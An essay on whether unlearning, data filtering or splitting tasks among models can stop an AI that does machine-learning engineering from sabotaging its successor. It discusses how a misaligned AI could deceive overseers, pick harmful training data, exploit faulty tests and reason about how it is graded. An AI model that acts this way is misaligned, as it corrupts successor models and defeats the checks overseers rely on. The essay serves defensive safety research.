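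Selecting training data, fine-tuning models and writing evaluations are useful both for doing machine-learning engineering and for sabotaging it. Which cyber result applies to these methods depends on what the developer puts in the forget set. If the set contains only texts about attacks on machine learning, such as instructions for corrupting a data set, the methods are closely related to the target, as introductory computer security was to hacking. That suggests a loss of 40% to 64%. If the set contains the methods themselves, they are the target, like the code-reading questions in WMDP-Cyber. The models lost 79% to 84% of their above-chance accuracy on that exam.

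General programming and reasoning skills would help a saboteur too, but no developer would try to remove them from a model that does machine-learning engineering. Unlearning could harm them only as a side effect of removing something else. The obvious comparison is College Computer Science, where scores showed no statistically significant loss under RMU but were also consistent with a large one. Nobody ran any programs that the models wrote.

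A single document often contains all three kinds of knowledge. A paper on testing for hidden misbehaviour may list the questions one company uses, explain how to write more questions like them, and include the program that runs the test. A developer who drops the paper to hide the list also loses the explanation and the program.

### Why influencing a successor relies on the job's own methods

An AI that helps build its successor may choose the documents the new model is trained on, decide which of its answers are rewarded, and write the tests it has to pass. Each of these choices shapes the new model, whatever the AI intends. Anyone who knows which training data make a model more honest also has a good idea of which data make it less honest.

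For example, Kyle O'Brien, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Geodesic Research, describes an experiment in which adding synthetic texts about well-behaved AIs to a model's pretraining data made the model better aligned. In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on synthetic texts about misaligned AIs, to confine misaligned behaviour to a specially marked mode. Both experiments involved writing documents and mixing them into the training data, so a model that had forgotten this technique couldn't help with either safety experiment.

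Hacking involves a separate, specialised step, turning a flaw into a working exploit, and Claude Opus 5 lagged mainly at that step. Choosing harmful training data has no such step for a developer to leave out, because it is the same task as choosing good training data, done with a different aim.

The other kinds of knowledge matter less for influencing a successor because they don't let the AI predict what a given set of data will do to a model. General programming knowledge lets the AI run the training program, and knowledge of safeguards affects whether the developer would notice a problem.

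### A worked prediction

The hacking results can give a rough forecast under four assumptions, none of which anyone has tested.

1. An invented model scores 85% on an invented four-choice exam in machine-learning engineering.
2. Machine-learning methods account for 60% of the questions and general programming for 40%. No question asks about safeguards.
3. Each group of questions loses the same share of above-chance accuracy as its counterpart lost under RMU. Mixtral-8x7B's small gain in College Computer Science counts as no change.
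4. If the developer removes only safeguard facts, the whole exam is as far from the target as College Computer Science was from hacking.

If the developer removes texts about sabotage and the model loses as much as Yi-34B lost in Computer Security, its score on the methods questions will be

$$85 - \frac{38}{59} \times (85 - 25) \approx 46$$

The table gives the forecast in per cent. The lower figures use Yi's losses and the higher ones use Mixtral's.

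| What the developer removes | Methods questions | Programming questions | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard facts | 76–85 | 76–85 | 76–85 |
| Texts about sabotaging machine learning | 46–61 | 76–85 | 58–71 |
| Machine-learning methods themselves | 35–38 | 76–85 | 51–57 |

The totals depend on the exam's composition, which is a guess. If 90% of the questions were about methods, the overall score after removing texts about sabotage would be 49% to 63%.

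A developer could also start from the loss it is willing to accept, such as 10% of the model's above-chance accuracy on methods. If this loss grows in proportion to the forgetting, then at RMU's rates the developer could remove only 13% to 20% of what the model knows from texts about sabotage, which would hardly be worth doing.

One experiment comes close to testing the forecast, although it used data filtering instead of unlearning. O'Brien, Kitts, Tice and Westover, of the AI safety organisations Geodesic and Redwood Research, trained language models from scratch with and without information relevant to subversion. They filtered out both strategies for subverting oversight and information about defences against them, so the experiment lies somewhere between the first two rows of the table. The filtered models knew significantly less about subversion but kept their general knowledge of machine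 learning.

This result fits the forecast for safeguard facts and is better than the forecast for texts about sabotage. One likely reason is that filtering doesn't disrupt activations that a model also needs for other subjects. But the experiment tested the models' general knowledge of machine learning. An engineer also has to apply that knowledge over a long task, and the models might have lost some finer knowledge, such as how to test another model.

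### The 2023 proposal

*The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), an essay on a personal blog, proposed removing such knowledge before any of these experiments were run. It argues that a misaligned AI would have to succeed the first time it tried to deceive competent overseers, and would need to know that it was a model in training, how training works, what its overseers want to see and roughly how they check. The author thinks that a model couldn't derive most of this knowledge from a small or irrelevant body of data but can read it on the internet, so developers should leave the documents that explain it out of the training data.

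The author expected large safety gains with almost no loss of general capability, reasoning that the "pareto frontier near our current position is extremely flat". A Pareto frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, here between safety and capability. Where it is flat, a developer can gain a lot of safety by giving up very little capability.

The bluntest version of the proposal would drop LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety, along with the machine-learning papers on arXiv, where scientists post their work. The author guessed that this would remove about 80% of the troublesome material. Ideally, developers would agree to do this together, but any of them could start alone.

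One objection the essay answers is that some developers plan to use AI models for alignment research, and those models need to know the field. The author would train a model without the material, test it for safety, and only then fine-tune it on alignment research while monitoring it closely. The author would still withhold some information from these models, including the exact protocols developers use to test them.

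Another objection is that machine-learning papers might improve a model's general reasoning, as computer code seems to. The author doubted this, at least for the two forums, which are a tiny part of a training set of trillions of tokens, and would accept weaker reasoning if the effect turned out to be real. The author also dismissed the complaint that good data are too scarce to discard, since companies already discard obscene or copyrighted text. The author conceded that a superintelligent AI might infer whatever the filter missed, but thought filtering would very likely still make a meaningful difference.

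The estimate that removal would do little harm is convincing for the forums but much less so for the machine-learning papers. The essay mostly considers the loss of general capability, which is a poor measure of engineering ability. A model that had read no machine-learning papers might reason just as well and still not know how to fine-tune another model. The essay proposes teaching the model the missing research after the safety tests, which would restore its knowledge of the methods. A model that does machine-learning engineering would then lack only the most secret class of information, facts about safeguards, so even this very broad proposal would end up removing only a narrow set of knowledge.

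It would still have one advantage over ordinary training. The developer would test the model before it learned about alignment research, when it had less idea of what the tests were for. But fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge, so a good result would not guarantee that the finished helper was safe. For this reason, the proposal includes close monitoring during fine-tuning.

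### Narrower filters and the objection about missing context

Readers of the essay's forum version, *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset*, thought that dropping whole websites was too crude. One suggested having GPT-4 search the data for a narrow set of topics, such as how developers will test AIs for deception. The author agreed that a more targeted filter could work. Another reader proposed a benchmark of how much a model knows about alignment. A developer would need such a test, like WMDP-Cyber for hacking, to tell whether a filter had worked.

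A third reader noticed that ChatGPT could explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method, but denied that its developer had used it. If that account is right, the model knew the method but did not report a fact about itself, which is the separation a narrow filter is meant to produce. But the denial is weak evidence that the fact was missing from the model's weights.

A second reason to filter emerged in 2025, when TurnTrout's *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* raised the possibility that writing about misaligned AIs makes models misaligned. Such text could then do harm even if it contained nothing useful to a saboteur. O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by removing almost all discussion of AI from the pretraining text of a model with about 7 billion weights. O'Brien reports a modest improvement on a simple test of alignment. Adding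 positive texts about AI worked far better, so the team did not make filtering a central recommendation.

Some alignment researchers object that broad filtering could teach a model worse habits. Suppose a model is learning to program by reinforcement learning, and one task has a faulty test that accepts a program that just prints the expected answer. Training will reinforce this shortcut whenever the model uses it. A model that has read about faulty tests may learn only that this test is faulty, but without that knowledge it may learn something broader, such as that cheating is acceptable. Filtering might make the model try the shortcut less often, but each success could do more damage.

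The objection is about how models generalise, and the modest improvement in O'Brien's experiment doesn't settle it, because a simple alignment test wouldn't necessarily reveal what a model later learns from flawed tasks. The objection matters especially for a model that does machine-learning engineering, because its job includes finding faulty tests in its successor's training. A filter that removed all discussion of how AIs cheat would remove some of the knowledge the model needs to find them.

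*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) proposes a filter that mostly avoids this problem because it targets the knowledge an engineer needs least. It would remove information about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms, and only from the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. A general explanation of why faulty tests are a problem could stay in. The proposal has narrowed considerably since 2023. Cam, a researcher at Geodesic, is confident that the filter would be somewhat useful, but says the reasons rest heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and wants more experiments before making formal recommendations.

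*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) gives a general reason to expect the narrower version to remove little useful knowledge. It argues that much harmful text, such as gory descriptions and conspiracy theories, has almost no mutual information with useful knowledge, which means that knowing one barely helps a model predict the other. A developer can filter such text with almost no loss, but filtering text that has both good and bad uses involves a real trade-off. A list of one company's test questions can probably be filtered with little loss, but a tutorial on fine-tuning clearly can't.

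### Reasons to expect a larger loss than in hacking

Unlearning could remove the knowledge that a model needs to do machine-learning engineering. A general assistant that forgets computer security can still help with tax returns and most programs, but an engineering model that can't judge training data is of little use in building models. Unlearning generally does less damage to knowledge that is less related to the forgotten subject, but using methods such as data selection takes almost the same knowledge as misusing them.

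Mistakes in machine learning are also easy to miss. A program with a missing bracket fails at once, and an agent can read the error message and try again. But a model trained on slightly contaminated data usually finishes training normally and may get an inflated test score. An AI that has lost some of its knowledge of methods therefore has fewer chances to notice and correct its errors.

Suppose a project involves five decisions about data or training, each as hard as an exam question, and a single wrong one spoils the result. These conditions are invented, and real decisions are neither independent nor equally hard. A model that is right 85% of the time would get all five right in 44% of projects. If it lost as much above-chance accuracy as Zephyr-7B lost in Computer Security, it would be right 55% of the time and get all five right in only 5% of projects.

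*On excluding dangerous information from training* proposes leaving out known vulnerabilities, techniques for exploiting them and tools for finding them, because the author considers this information narrow and self-contained. A reader objected that the model would write insecure code. The author convinced the reader that secure programming requires knowledge of common mistakes, which should probably stay in the data, but hardly any knowledge of exploitation. Compilers and operating systems apply many of the defences against exploits without the programmer's help.

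But the list of things to leave out includes fuzzers and the capabilities of anti-virus software, and MMLU's introductory security exam covers both. Even an expert who is trying to keep such a list narrow can still put textbook material on it by mistake.

The reply about compilers is also weaker for machine learning. A programmer can rely on defences that specialists have already built into the tools. In machine learning, many of the corresponding defences are checks that engineers write for each new model, and an AI system working as an engineer may be asked to write them. A system that maintains a company's evaluations needs knowledge of those evaluations, so even the narrowest removal of safeguard facts would impair it.

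### Reasons to expect a smaller loss

Better unlearning methods could change the forecast more than anything else. Projected-gradient unlearning removed 61% of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on hacking questions but only 7.5% of its above-chance accuracy in Computer Security. At that rate, a developer willing to lose 10% of a model's ability in machine-learning methods could remove about 80% of its knowledge of sabotage, compared with 13% to 20% at RMU's rates. The 80% estimate is very uncertain because of sampling error, and the true figure could be as low as 19%.

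Filters have improved too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filter that selects individual tokens, whereas older filters drop whole documents. It could hide one company's test questions in a paper but leave the explanation of how to write such questions. According to the review of this work in *DETER* (2026), filtering by token gives a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining, and its advantage grows with the size of the model. Nobody can label the sabotage-relevant tokens in a web-sized collection without mistakes, but token filtering tolerates some wrong labels if the developer uses enough computing power for pretraining.

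The hacking experiments may overstate the unintended loss of ability. Some of the fall in Computer Security scores was probably intended, the models unlearned biology at the same time, and their retain set contained hardly any computing. A developer preparing a model for machine-learning engineering would surely include a great deal of ordinary machine-learning text in the retain set, although text so close to the target might also weaken the unlearning.

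The results from frontier models are more encouraging. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 both became excellent programmers without some or all deliberate cyber training, although they may have lost a little ability that their scores don't show. Leaving sabotage exercises out of a machine-learning engineering model's training is therefore unlikely to ruin its engineering ability. The benefit of leaving them out is less certain, because both frontier models still became very capable hackers.

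The reasons for optimism apply mostly to facts about safeguards and to texts that are plainly about sabotage, where better targeting can separate the unwanted knowledge from the rest. They apply little to the methods used to shape a successor model. An engineer learns what good and bad training data do from the same experiments, so even a precise filter can't separate the two kinds of knowledge. A small predicted loss is therefore plausible for removals that leave knowledge of these methods intact, although they are the most direct way to influence a successor.

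A developer could check this forecast by making a capable open model unlearn texts about sabotaging machine learning. The original and altered versions would each choose training data, fine-tune a small model and write a test for it, and people who didn't know which version had done the work would grade the results. An exam on machine learning would show whether the altered version had lost knowledge, and the grades would show whether that loss made its engineering work worse. The comparison should include a version retrained by the same amount on an irrelevant forget set, since retraining alone can damage a model.

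### What removal buys if the model can learn again

An AI that does machine-learning engineering reads a company's code, documentation and records of earlier training runs, any of which may describe the safeguards. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use knowledge that had been filtered out of their training data when it appeared in their context, so removing a fact from the weights achieves little if the AI can open a file that contains it. The company also has to restrict access to that file, much as it would for a new employee who didn't need it.

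Restricting files isn't enough either, because some of the information is public. O'Brien points out that future models will learn from detailed post-mortems of a recent incident at OpenAI unless developers filter them out, though he is unsure how much this would help a misaligned model. *Consider keeping your threat models private* suggests that people who think of a new way AI could cause harm should tell only those who can act on it, to keep the idea out of training sets. It acknowledges that researchers outside the leading organisations would lose access to the ideas, and the field would lose their criticism. Secrecy would be even harder to defend for an incident that affected the public.

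If a developer has not yet published a safeguard, though, keeping it private is the easiest way to keep knowledge of it out of a model. This requires no classifier and can't damage the model's other abilities.

The model may also relearn the missing material through training. With hacking knowledge, the worry is that outside attackers will retrain the model, so developers want to make relearning slow. But the developer of a model that does machine-learning engineering will retrain it routinely to keep it up to date with the company's code and methods. Models have sometimes recovered unlearned hazardous abilities after training on a few unrelated examples, so even well-chosen engineering data might bring back what the developer had removed.

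Filtering from the start tends to be more durable, but not always. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that filtering the training data of specialised protein models was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning. *DETER* aims for greater durability by repeatedly suppressing a subject during pretraining, so that a model needs more fine-tuning to learn it afterwards. This could suit safeguard facts, but it would suit machine-learning methods badly. The plan in the 2023 essay depends on teaching a model those methods once it has passed its safety tests, and more effective suppression would increase the fine-tuning needed to do so.

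Finally, a capable model may work out what its developer removed. OpenAI found that, during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, its o3 and newer models reasoned more and more about how their tasks were graded or overseen. The increase appeared in tests of capability and games as well as in tests of alignment. This shows that ordinary training can encourage a model to think about the subject that a developer has filtered, although it doesn't show that the models' conclusions were correct.

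Facts that somebody chose arbitrarily are good targets for unlearning, because they are the hardest for a model to infer and the easiest for an engineer to do without. A model that understands machine learning can work out that its developer probably tests it, because any sensible developer would, but it can't work out which questions are on the test.

Removing general methods would help much less. *On excluding dangerous information from training* (Roger) predicted that a model could recover excluded hacking knowledge only if it could learn well from its context or invent techniques by itself. Roger thought such models were further off than other sources of risk. That was reasonable at the time, but models can now read source code and produce working exploits. A model with comparable skill in machine learning could run a few small experiments to find out what a type of training data does.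 Removing the methods would then reduce the model's ability somewhat and only delay it in relearning them. The delay could still be useful if, as Roger hoped, the model had to do this work where a monitor could see it.

### Separate models for separate tasks

A developer could divide the engineering work among several models instead of removing knowledge from one. The hacking proposal suggested that security testers, scientists and others with a special need could train narrow models, which would carry less risk than general ones. The alignment helpers in the 2023 essay are a version of the same idea.

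The three kinds of knowledge suggest dividing machine-learning engineering among three models. One could make training programs run faster, which requires general programming skill and some knowledge of hardware but no knowledge of safeguards. Another could select data and fine-tune models without knowing which tests will be run on them. A third could write and run those tests without any say over the training data. Companies divide financial duties in a similar way, so that the person who approves a payment isn't the one who records it.

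Training several large models from scratch would be very expensive, but a modular method called GRAM may make it unnecessary. AE Studio (2026), which developed GRAM with Anthropic, announced that the method trains a single model to keep chosen kinds of dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which the developer can remove before release. In the company's tests, one such model matched several models trained separately from scratch at every size tried, and the removed knowledge stayed out when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. These results come from AE Studio's own press release, and the company has an interest in them, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also cited the work as potentially promising.

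AE Studio's examples are advanced virology and cyberattack techniques, and machine-learning methods would be harder to isolate. A module for facts about safeguards looks feasible, and the developer could leave it out of every model except the one that writes tests. But any model that selects data or does fine-tuning would need the module that covers those tasks, so removing that module would protect against misuse by customers but not against the model that does the engineering.

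Dividing the work also makes debugging harder. To debug a training run, an engineer often needs to see which test questions the new model fails, which reveals something about the test. If the developer reports only a total score, finding the fault will take longer. Anthropic has already had to draw a similar boundary around machine-learning tasks. O'Brien, who was doing safety research, found that the guardrails on its Fable model let him organise and monitor training runs but flagged ambitious attempts to speed up the computing infrastructure, especially analysis of timing records from graphics processors. When a task is flagged, he has to use an older type of model, and he wasn't yet sure how much this would affect his work.

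Separating tasks among models also doesn't help much if all the models have the same fault. Suppose, for illustration, that each base model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the model that selects data and the model that tests the result come from unrelated base models, and their faults are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are misaligned. If a developer makes both by fine-tuning the same base model, the chance could be close to 10%. Two modular versions of one model would have the same problem, since they share everything except the removed modules.

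A developer could reduce the risk by using a different base model for testing, or by having people write the most important tests. Either way, the model that selects the training data would still be able to select it badly.
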